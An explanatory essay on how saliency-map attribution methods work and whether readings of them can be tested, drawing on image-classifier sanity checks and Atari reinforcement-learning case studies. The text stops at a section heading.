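# Whether saliency-map explanations can be tested against outcomes or mainly confirm what readers expect

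## What a saliency map claims and what could prove it wrong

A saliency map is a picture, or a passage of coloured text, that shows a score for each part of a machine-learning model's input. People use these maps to find out how much each part mattered to the model's output. Researchers have made them for photographs, film reviews, video games and medical scans. On a photograph of a dog, for instance, the map may show the muzzle in red and the lawn in blue, and a viewer will probably conclude that the model recognised the dog by its muzzle. It is unclear whether any observation could show such a conclusion to be wrong, or whether it mostly reflects what the reader already expected.

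The models are neural networks, which are long formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, engineers run examples with known answers through the formula and shift the weights a little each time, so that the output moves towards the right answer. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained theirs on 1.2 million images sorted into 1,000 classes. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a mathematical function that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns 1,000 scores, one per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Many networks have a last step, the softmax, that turns the scores into probabilities adding up to one. Nobody wrote down the rule that leads from pixels to scores, and the formula has too many weights for anyone to simply read the rule off it. An attribution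 method is a procedure meant to fill that gap. It takes the function, one input and one class, and returns a number for each part of the input. Displaying these numbers as colours produces the saliency map.

### How the scores come about

The gradient map is the simplest saliency map. Simonyan and colleagues start from the case in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, so the size of each weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum can approximate it close to any given image. The weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rates at which the score changes when pixel i gets slightly brighter and everything else stays the same. Together these rates form the gradient, and the map shows their sizes, Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|. A single backward pass through the network computes them all. *Towards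 better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out that taking the absolute value removes the difference between pixels that count for the class and pixels that count against it.

Masking is cruder and easier to understand. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. The score for part i is the drop in output when that part is replaced: Rᵢ = S(x) − S(x with part i replaced). In one photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". Choosing the replacement is difficult because a grey square adds its own edges and colour. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing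 and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blurred a spot instead: new frame = (1 − M) × frame + M × blurred frame, with M strongest at the chosen pixel and fading with distance. Their score is half the squared change in the program's outputs. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used an optimiser to search for the smallest mask that makes the class score collapse. The size of the masked area also affects the map, and Ancona and colleagues found that it highlighted the main subject only when they used larger patches.

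Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to fix a defect of the plain gradient. Their toy example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would show x as irrelevant, although the function depends on nothing else. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′, an input that stands for "nothing there" (for photographs, a black image), to the real input, then multiplies each average by that feature's distance from the baseline: IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα. In the toy example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average of ½ times the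 distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the function rose. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

Grad-CAM works with layers inside the network rather than directly with pixels. Image classifiers build stacks of small grids, each of which records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) take the last stack, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell, and average the gradients over each grid to get one weight per grid. They then add up the weighted grids and set negative values to zero. For two networks widely used at the time, the resulting map is 14 by 14 cells, which is stretched over the photograph as a blurred colour overlay. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block 16 pixels wide, so the map can show that a cat mattered more than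 the dog next to it but can hardly show which of the cat's stripes mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and for finer detail they multiply the map by a sharper gradient image.

### One function, two rankings

These methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = 3·x₁ + x₂ has an output of 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 at x = (0.1, 2). The gradient is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, which ranks x₁ first. But setting only x₁ to zero lowers the output by 0.3, while setting only x₂ to zero lowers it by 2.0, which ranks x₂ first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives 0.3 for x₁ and 2.0 for x₂.

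Both rankings are right. The gradient shows which input to nudge for the largest change, while the removal scores show how much each input contributed to the 2.3. Ancona and colleagues call these two kinds of score local and global, respectively, and illustrate them with an investment example. Let the capital in ten years be C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. Another dollar in the second adds nearly ten times as much to C as another dollar in the first, yet the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the distinction and concludes that maps should be compared with others of the same kind.

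"Removal" has no fixed meaning either. If x₂ is usually around 1.9, then 1.9 represents its absence better than 0 does. Replacing x₂ with 1.9 lowers the output by only 0.1, so x₁, at 0.3, ranks first again even though the function is the same.

When the function is not a weighted sum, attribution methods can disagree about how much credit each input deserves. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits x₁ with the whole output of 1. Shapley–Shubik, a method economists devised for sharing the costs of a project, credits each input with ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result "seems somewhat subjective". Setting each input to zero in turn credits each with 1, for a total of twice the output.

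With many classes, there are also more questions to confuse. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and find that the field still has no consensus on the purpose of a saliency map. A map that highlights fur texture may be useful to someone comparing two breeds but useless to someone asking why the network chose a dog over a cat. So some disputes about whether a map is "correct" arise because people are asking different questions, and experiments will not settle those disputes.

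### Arithmetic, faithfulness and the reading

When somebody points at a bright patch on a saliency map and concludes that the network recognises dogs by their muzzles, they are making a claim about arithmetic, a claim about what this network's output depends on, and a claim about muzzles. People often treat these as one claim, but each can be wrong in a different way.

The arithmetic claim is that the method's formula, applied to this network and this input, gives these numbers. Recomputing them could refute it. For a gradient, one can brighten a pixel very slightly and check whether the network's score changes at the stated rate. For integrated gradients, one can add up the map's values and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). A mismatch means a bug or, for integrated gradients, too few steps in the average (Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300). The calculation would be just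 as correct for a network that had learned nothing, so its correctness is very little reason to trust the map.

A map is faithful when its scores match what the model's output depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set a more ambitious ideal, that a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Nobody can inspect a reasoning process directly, so in practice researchers test a map by intervention, deliberately changing the input, the environment or the model to see what happens. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that claim can be tested. Erasing the parts with the highest scores should change the output, while erasing those with the lowest scores should leave it about the same. If erasing the highest-scored parts has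 no effect, the map is wrong about that network, even if the scores were calculated correctly.

For a photograph of a truck, Fong and Vedaldi compared their own mask with another method's map, which highlighted the back bumper. If that map was right, perturbing the bumper should have lowered the score for "truck", but the score rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

Tests of this kind have limits, one of which has been proved mathematically. Ancona and colleagues considered the requirement that, for any group of n pixels, the scores add up to the change in output when the whole group is masked. Masking one pixel at a time meets this requirement by construction for n = 1, and integrated gradients meets it when the group is the entire image. But none of the methods they compared can meet it for every n unless the model behaves like a weighted sum, in which case all the methods agree anyway. For example,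 if both inputs to min(x₁, x₂) are 1, setting either or both to 0 lowers the output by 1, so each score would have to be 1 and their sum would also have to be 1. One number per pixel is not enough to describe pixels that work in combination. Jacovi and Goldberg, for more general reasons, consider perfect faithfulness a "unicorn" and want researchers to say how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of looking for the counterexample that every method has.

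Deletion tests also have a practical limit. Removing parts of a photograph produces an image unlike those the network was trained on, and Sundararajan and colleagues worry that the score may drop for that reason alone. They could not find an experiment that would separate the effects of the damaged image from faults in the network and faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic in general, since an experimenter can also build a network whose behavior is known in advance, but it is a fair warning about any single deletion test.

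The reading is the claim about the model that a person draws from the map, and it nearly always goes further than the map. The map scores a patch of pixels in one image, while the reading names a thing ("muzzle", "spoon", "tunnel") and usually extends to images nobody has looked at yet. To refute a reading, one has to change the thing it names. Fong and Vedaldi did this with a picture that their network classified as "chocolate sauce". Their mask landed on a spoon rather than on the jar of sauce, where one might expect it. When they perturbed the spoon and the jar in turn, the spoon affected the score more. They also looked through some of the "chocolate sauce" images in ImageNet, where spoons appeared to be more common than jars. The reading "this network uses spoons as a sign of chocolate sauce" could have failed either test and survived both, though the check on the images was informal.

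Other readings do worse. One is that a program playing the Atari game Breakout aims at tunnels in the wall of bricks, which *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) tested by moving the tunnel. A reading can also be false when the map is faithful. Google PAIR's interactive essay *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022) includes a network that tells cats from dogs by the animal's colour. Its saliency maps highlight the face and body, and they may be right about location, because that is where the colour is. But a visitor who sees the face highlighted thinks of eyes and noses, and would discover the mistake only by changing a cat's colour.

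### A map that looks right

That visitor's map was plausible, meaning it looked right to a person, whether or not it was faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility similarly, as being convincing about the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. People can judge plausibility just by looking at the map, which makes it easy to mistake for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot judge faithfulness this way, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the map. They worry more about a map that is plausible but unfaithful than about one that looks like noise. They imagine a judge who is given a defendant's risk score and a convincing but false explanation of where it came from.

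A saliency map can also be useful without showing how a system arrived at its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with the colours than without them, since they would soon learn to distrust answers with coloured punctuation. Yet by design, the colours have nothing to do with how the system arrived at its answer.

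For some years, researchers nevertheless usually judged new methods by looking at the maps. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reviews the best-known early methods, including plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, and finds that their evaluation prioritized how the maps looked. She quotes the paper that introduced a later smoothing technique, which said it would follow earlier work and assess its maps by eye because there was no ground truth (knowledge of what the model really relies on). Ancona and colleagues warned at the time that people will prefer the method whose maps best match their expectations and mark down a method that reflects the network better. They show how this might happen with a handwritten zero. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty middle of the digit, which might seem right to a viewer because the empty middle is what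 distinguishes a zero. One-pixel masking left the middle blank. When they deleted pixels in order of their scores, the masking map did better for about the first 20 pixels and integrated gradients did better after that, neither of which the viewer's reasoning about the empty middle would have predicted.

A claim is falsifiable when some possible observation would show it to be false. For example, one early bus would disprove "The number 12 bus never comes before ten past eight", but no arrival time could disprove "The bus comes when it is ready". The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific statement about the world. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) takes as its motto his words that a statement that is not falsifiable "does not speak about reality".

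Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or accept evidence that fits existing beliefs. Someone who has decided that a colleague is careless will remember the three emails with typos and not the forty without. People can do this in good faith, but the evidence has to be loose enough for them to pick out what fits.

Saliency maps supply plenty of that. Take the claim that a network "looks at the relevant parts of the dog". If the muzzle is bright, the claim holds. If the ears are bright it holds as well, and if the whole animal is bright it certainly does. If the lawn is bright, then dogs are often on lawns and the network has learned about context. A reader with a claim this vague and a map this plausible has nothing to be wrong about, and will come away from each new map a little more confident. Leavitt and Morcos compare the inspection of such pictures to a Rorschach test, in which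 people see their own preoccupations in an ink blot. They do not want to do away with intuition. They want researchers to use it for framing hypotheses, with a stated outcome that would count against them. (Whether a reading without any such outcome can still be weak evidence, or is no evidence at all, is disputed.)

For the dog, a testable claim would be that covering the muzzle lowers the probability of "dog" by at least half, while covering an equally large piece of lawn lowers it by less than a tenth. These thresholds are arbitrary, and others could be reasonable. But after writing down the claim before seeing the map, we would have to count a map that highlights the lawn as evidence against it. We would also have to count it as evidence against the claim if covering the muzzle didn't change the probability.

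## Atari agents and the claim that they aim at tunnels

A claim of this kind is easier to test in a video game than on a photograph, because an experimenter can move objects in the game and see what happens next. The players in these experiments are agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect as many points as possible, a method called reinforcement learning. For Atari games, the agent is usually a neural network that takes the last few frames of the screen and returns a score for each joystick move, often with an estimate of the points still to come. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing a move based on the screen.

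In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Clearing a whole column opens a tunnel, and a ball that gets through it bounces around above the wall and removes many bricks quickly. Mnih and colleagues suggested in *Nature* in 2015 that good agents learn to dig such tunnels. Greydanus and colleagues later found that their blur-based saliency maps highlighted the tunnel, and wrote that their agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. Readers could easily conclude from this that the agent aims at tunnels. Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen examined this interpretation and others like it in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*.

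### Forty-six readings

They began by surveying 90 papers that cited work introducing one of four kinds of saliency map: gradient maps, blur maps, object maps and attention maps. Object maps are made by painting over a whole object, such as a ghost, in the background colour and recording how the outputs change. Some networks have a built-in step that gives more weight to some parts of the screen than to others, and attention maps display those weights.

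Eleven of the papers used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and Atrey and colleagues list 46 claims from them. All 46 treat a bright region as what the agent is focusing on. Forty also explain the agent's behaviour, and only three come with a further experiment. In one, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that their agent had not learned to surface for oxygen in the submarine game Seaquest, so they let it play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. In another, Annasamy and Sycara suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet beside the route, and the agent left it uneaten. They also inverted a formation of ships in Space Invaders, and their agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear it. The results were consistent with all three readings of the maps, though each experiment could have contradicted the reading it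 tested.

Of the 46 claims, 17 come from a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues and 8 from Greydanus and colleagues, so the percentages partly reflect the habits of two groups. Counted by paper, the share with an experiment is still low, at two of eleven. Yang and colleagues also provide an example of how far an interpretation can go beyond its saliency map. In the racing game Enduro, the bright region moved from the other cars to the counter of cars left to overtake, and they commented that "the agent celebrates in advance".

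Atrey and colleagues single out a claim about Seaquest, a game in which the player's submarine rescues divers and shoots at enemies. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016) printed three saliency maps of scenes with a diver. They write that in one scene the diver "is noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy", and the submarine shoots at it. They say the network notices both a diver and an enemy in another scene, and fails to notice the diver in the last.

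Captions like these can explain any saliency map. If the diver is dark, the agent did not notice it. If the diver is bright and the submarine shoots at it, the agent misunderstood it, and if the submarine picks up a bright diver, the agent presumably understood it. The claim that the agent mistakes divers for enemies does not distinguish it from an agent that simply fires a lot, so no map or game could count against the claim as worded. Zahavy and colleagues also report that the agent learned not to surface without at least one diver, which suggests that it had learned something about what divers are for. An experimenter could make the claim testable by putting a diver and an enemy in turn at the same spot in the same scene and counting the shots at each. An agent that takes divers for enemies should fire about equally often at both.

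Many of the other claims can be tested as written. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, a 2015 paper by Bogdanovic and colleagues says that the agent correctly ignores a line of distant cars. This could be tested by deleting those cars and checking whether the agent's moves change. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* describes such explanations as "often unfalsifiable", but its survey counts claims made without experiments, not claims that no experiment could refute. The problem with much of the list seems to be that nobody tested the claims.

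### From a bright patch to a prediction

To make readings testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a sentence with three blanks:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

X stands for things on the screen, R is what the network has supposedly learned about them, and B is what the agent then does over many frames. For Breakout, the claim becomes that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The step from salience to learning is a conjecture, since bricks could be salient for many other reasons. But anyone who fills in B has to name a behavior that other people can watch for, whereas an explanation such as "misunderstood as an enemy" specifies almost no behavior.

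The next step is to test the prediction by changing something. Most saliency methods change only pixels, for example by blurring the ball or painting over a ghost. They leave the game state, the game's internal record of where everything is, the same. Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion. The resulting frame is unfamiliar to the network because the game would never have drawn it. Atrey and colleagues instead change the game state and let the game draw the new frame.

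The change must also leave the relevant concept intact. Reflecting a wall of bricks left to right moves the tunnel but keeps it a tunnel, so they call this change semantics-preserving. Teleporting the player to a new position is riskier because it also alters the player's distance from everything else. They call interventions that disturb more than the experimenter intended "fat-hand", a term borrowed from research on causation.

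The standard Atari emulator makes it very hard to edit a game in this way, so the same laboratory had already rewritten some of the games. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) describes versions that a researcher can pause, edit and resume. Atrey and colleagues used these versions to measure the average saliency in a small box around an object before and after a change. They reasoned that if the saliency map highlights bricks because the network has learned to recognise tunnels, it should also highlight a tunnel somewhere else.

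### Moving the tunnel

For the Breakout test, the researchers started from a frame in which the saliency map highlighted the tunnel, and shifted the wall of bricks sideways. Saliency on the tunnel fell when the wall moved left and rose when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right in that frame, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks. They then mirrored the scene, once reflecting only the bricks and once reflecting the bricks, ball and paddle together. The original pattern did not return in any of these versions, even though the fully mirrored scene keeps the ball, paddle and tunnel in the same relation to each other. The tunnel's saliency in the original frame therefore depended on its place on the screen, and can't be explained by the tunnel itself or its position relative to the ball and paddle.

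This refutes one reading of the map, that the region is bright because the agent recognises a tunnel there. It does not refute the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, because that claim is about how the agent moves the paddle to direct the ball, and the test measured only saliency. An agent that aimed at tunnels, but only those on the right, could easily produce these maps. Atrey and colleagues are careful about this in one caption, where they write that the hypothesis "does not hold for all possible tunnels".

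Foley and colleagues tested the behaviour itself. For each brick in the wall, they removed the rest of its column, so that only that brick stood between the ball and a finished tunnel. An agent that aims at tunnels should knock that brick out quickly, wherever the column is. They gave the agent one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play, and ran 30 trials for each brick. The median time to hit the last brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick's position. An agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and one trained for 50 million steps preferred the centre column, whatever the wall looked like. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) describe the same pattern in *Toybox*. The agent cleared a centre column very quickly, the column to its left more slowly, and most other bricks more slowly still.

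The agents played competently. The one with more training averaged 777 points, out of 864 for clearing both levels. It also coped well when the experimenters launched the ball at unusual angles, so it was possible to pass these tests.

A habit of hitting the ball to one place would explain much of what people saw. In ordinary games, the tunnel opens where the agent always hits, so the ball goes through it. A viewer who believes that the agent aims at tunnels will see no counterexample in these games, because the habit and the aim would lead to different shots only if somebody moved the tunnel. The behavioural tests used agents trained with PPO, while the saliency test used A2C, so this explanation is likely but not certain for the agent with the bright tunnel.

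### The score display in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the player has to walk along every passage while avoiding enemies. On the agent's saliency maps, the player's figure was almost always bright, and the displayed score was often just as bright. A human doesn't need to read the score to play, but Amidar runs the same way every time, so Atrey and colleagues thought the agent might be using the score to work out how far along its usual route it was and which way to turn next.

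They changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. At each step they compared the altered game with the original, recording the difference in points earned and the difference in the saliency of the score. They then calculated the correlation r between the two differences. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relation. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true correlation were zero. The results for object maps were as follows.

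| Change to the displayed score | r | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | below 0.001 |
| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | below 0.001 |
| Frozen at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | below 0.001 |

All four changes affected the points the agent earned, typically because it died early, and some did much more damage than others. The saliency of the score stayed close to its original course throughout. Atrey and colleagues conclude that very similar saliency maps can accompany very different play.

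That conclusion holds, although the statistics need a correction. They write that all but one of these correlations are insignificant, but by the p-values in their appendix, three of the four are significant. The correlations are still weak, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Some of that may come from how they handled deaths. After an agent died, they kept its points at the last value and set its saliency to zero, which pushes both differences up together. The correlations for blur maps were between −0.10 and −0.02.

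This case counts partly in the map's favor. The map marked the score as important, and play suffered when the experimenters changed the score, so the network's output does depend on it. Few people would have thought to check the score without the map. But the map did not show how much harm a given change would do. The results also fit the idea that the agent uses the score as a guide, like a page number, though the test was not strict. In training, each score had always appeared with the same stage of the maze, so a score of 3,000 at the start of a game was an unfamiliar input. It might have disrupted the network even if the agent had never used the score as a guide.

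### Enemies near and far

On the Amidar maps, enemies also seemed to light up as they came closer to the player. In the three-part template, this becomes: enemies are salient, so the agent has learned to identify enemies close to it, resulting in successful avoidance. To check the impression, Atrey and colleagues took 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's distance from the player with its saliency on the object map. If near enemies are brighter, r should be negative. For enemy 4 it was, at −0.275. For enemy 3 it was 0.119, so that enemy was slightly brighter when it was further away, and for enemies 1 and 5 it was close to zero. (The figures for enemy 2 do not fit together, since an r of −0.298 over 1,000 frames cannot have a p-value of 0.35.)

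Atrey and colleagues then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. The correlation for enemy 4 nearly vanished (r = −0.028), and the other enemies showed no significant relation either. The researchers treat the case as an example of how people see spurious correlations.

The numbers don't quite support this. The slope, which is the change in saliency per unit of distance, was −0.008 for enemy 4 in ordinary play and −0.011 under intervention, so it did not shrink. The estimate under intervention was very imprecise. Its p-value of 0.75 implies a standard error of about 0.035, more than four times the slope in ordinary play, so the experiment couldn't distinguish the original slope from zero.

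The blur maps are a bigger problem for Atrey and colleagues' conclusion. They write that they found no correlation with this method, but their appendix gives negative correlations for all five enemies in ordinary play, from −0.191 to −0.320, all with very small p-values. Distance explains at most about a tenth of the variation, but a viewer who thought nearer enemies looked brighter on these maps would have been right. Under intervention, only enemy 1 still showed a significant correlation (r = −0.126, p = 0.01). One such result among five enemies is weak evidence, though enemy 1 also had the most data.

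Tosch and colleagues changed how the enemies move to test whether the agent avoids them, which none of these measurements shows. Enemies in Amidar appear to walk fixed loops. The researchers replaced the loops with other movement, such as random turns or chasing the player on sight, and started the enemies close to the player. The agent did surprisingly well until they disabled the jump button, which lets the player get past an enemy. Then it died quickly with every kind of movement except the loops it had trained on. They concluded that agents may have memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. If so, an enemy moved off its loop is another unfamiliar input, which makes the intervention on distance harder to interpret as well.

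Atrey and colleagues conclude from the three cases that saliency maps are exploratory rather than explanatory tools, meaning that a map can suggest a hypothesis but another experiment has to test it. The score display case supports using maps to suggest hypotheses, the tunnel case supports the warning that those hypotheses need testing, and the enemies case adds little to either point. Three cases from two games can show that people sometimes misread saliency maps, but they can't establish how often this happens.

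### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and trained agents easily beat the computer opponent. Their saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, the only things that move. From these maps, the agents seem to be playing sensibly, watching the ball and aiming past their opponent.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a different strategy after building an agent whose decisions people can read. The agent takes a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and chooses a move with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the computer opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay.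 Over 100,000 frames, the correlation between the height of the opponent's paddle and the height of the ball was 0.996.

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether ordinary agents had learned the same shortcut by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. In the normal game, ordinary agents had averaged 16.4 points, compared with 14.6 for a human and −20.7 for random moves. With the opponent hidden, both the ordinary and the readable agents fell to about the level of random play. A readable agent trained without the opponent in its list of objects learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible.

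A missing opponent is an unfamiliar input, so an ordinary agent might fail for that reason alone. However, *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported a similar failure with the opponent visible. Its agents trained against a paddle that always followed the ball, and they often won with the full 21 points. Against a human, or a paddle that followed the ball only when the ball was approaching it, they did no better than random moves. The paper suggests they had been using the opponent's paddle as an additional indicator of the ball's position.

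Delfosse and colleagues say that their results call into question both the faithfulness and the granularity of saliency maps. The complaint about granularity is better founded. The maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, and the agents did depend on it, so the maps were faithful on that point. But a highlighted paddle fits both an agent that is trying to get the ball past its opponent and one that uses its opponent to find the ball, and a reader can't tell from the map which it is. To show that the maps were unfaithful, someone would have to hide the ball and find that play hardly changed.

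Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended this kind of test to many more games. They write that the Pong maps mislead viewers into thinking that the agent attends to all the relevant objects, and that only altering the game can expose the shortcut. But the decision tree had already exposed it. They mostly made the games easier, because an agent that fails at a harder game may just have found it too hard. In their version of Freeway, for example, the cars don't move, so the chicken can walk straight across. They compared agents with about 130 people on 15 altered games. People did better than on the original in 13 of them, although some of that gain may have come from practice. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15. These results are strong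 evidence against inferring human-like skill from a high score or a sensible-looking map. They don't show which cue an agent relied on in each game, and some of the easier versions may also have been unfamiliar inputs for the agents.

### Saliency maps in reinforcement learning since 2020

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts explanations by whether they are about an agent's whole policy, a sequence of its actions, or a single action in one situation. Under this scheme, a saliency map of a single frame is about one action, while "it aims at tunnels" is about a policy, so a reader needs evidence from many more situations to get from the map to the claim. Saulières lists 88 works that make the policy itself readable, for example as a set of rules or a decision tree. He also notes that research on agents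 has relatively few counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the agent to act differently.

Some researchers kept interpreting saliency maps much as before. *Action Q-Transformer* (2023) presents attention maps for Seaquest that highlight the oxygen gauge when the submarine is running out of oxygen. The paper infers that agents "correctly recognize the need to replenish oxygen". Yet *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) had found some saliency on the same gauge for an agent that never learned to surface. That paper's explanation was that the agent realised the gauge was important but had not learned what to do about it. The two papers used different agents and different kinds of map, so their results don't conflict. But saliency on the gauge evidently doesn't show whether an agent will surface.

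The 2020 paper also infers from another Seaquest map that the agent has learned its behaviour by heart and could hardly react if a fish suddenly swam diagonally across the screen. This is a much better kind of claim because anyone with an editable version of the game could test it by adding such a fish.

Another way to test readings of saliency maps is to ask people to predict what an agent will do next. If maps reveal the reasons for an agent's moves, people who see them should predict better than people who don't. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced object maps in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* and ran this test with one group that saw the maps and another that saw plain screenshots. On the harder of their prediction tasks, the map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.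 The screenshot group did better on one trial and the map group on two others. Iyer and colleagues thought that a clearer tutorial and longer training might have helped people use the maps.

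## Scrambled networks and deleted pixels

A computer can run two kinds of test on thousands of photographs without anyone looking at the saliency maps. One replaces the network's learned values with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. The other deletes the pixels with the highest scores on the map and checks whether the network's output changes. These tests don't require volunteers, whom Iyer and colleagues needed to find out whether the maps help people, or games whose contents can be moved around, which Atrey and colleagues needed.

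### Scrambling the weights

Training changes only a network's weights, so a map that shows what the network has learned should change when the weights do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps meet this requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They used Inception v3, a widely used classifier trained on ImageNet, and computed a map for a photograph, such as one of a junco, a small bird. Then they replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and computed the map for the same photograph again. They continued down the network, randomizing one more layer each time, until the whole network was random after 17 steps. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as they were.

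They compared each new map with the original in several ways, including Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the pixels' scores, not their size. Each pixel gets a rank in each map, from 1 for the lowest score to n for the highest. If d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks, then ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)). A ρ of 1 means that both maps rank the pixels in the same order, and a ρ near 0 means that there is little or no correlation between the two orders.

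The result can depend on whether the scores keep their minus signs. Suppose four pixels score 4, 3, −2 and −1 before scrambling and 4, −3, 2 and −1 afterwards. Their ranks are 4, 3, 1, 2 before and 4, 1, 3, 2 after, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. Without the signs, the scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1 both times, and ρ is 1. Dropping the signs hides the fact that the second pixel counted for the class in the original network but counts against it in the scrambled one.

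Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps both changed, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its finer detail from guided backpropagation, failed in the same way.

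Integrated gradients and gradient × input (the gradient at each pixel multiplied by the pixel's value) are harder to classify. The bird was still visible in their maps after several rounds of scrambling, and the rank correlation without signs also showed this similarity. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected in 2018 that their method passes if the signs are kept. They were right about the correlation, but someone looking at the map will probably still see a bird.

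In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of altering the network's weights. They used small greyscale images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST), so a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. They trained networks on these images until the networks gave the assigned label more than 95% of the time. A network can only do this by memorising its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared the saliency maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

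Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke into more disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, many scores changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could take such a map for a legitimate explanation. They ask readers to imagine the same thing with CT scans. If a map stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it can't explain how scans and diagnoses are related.

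### Why outlines survive

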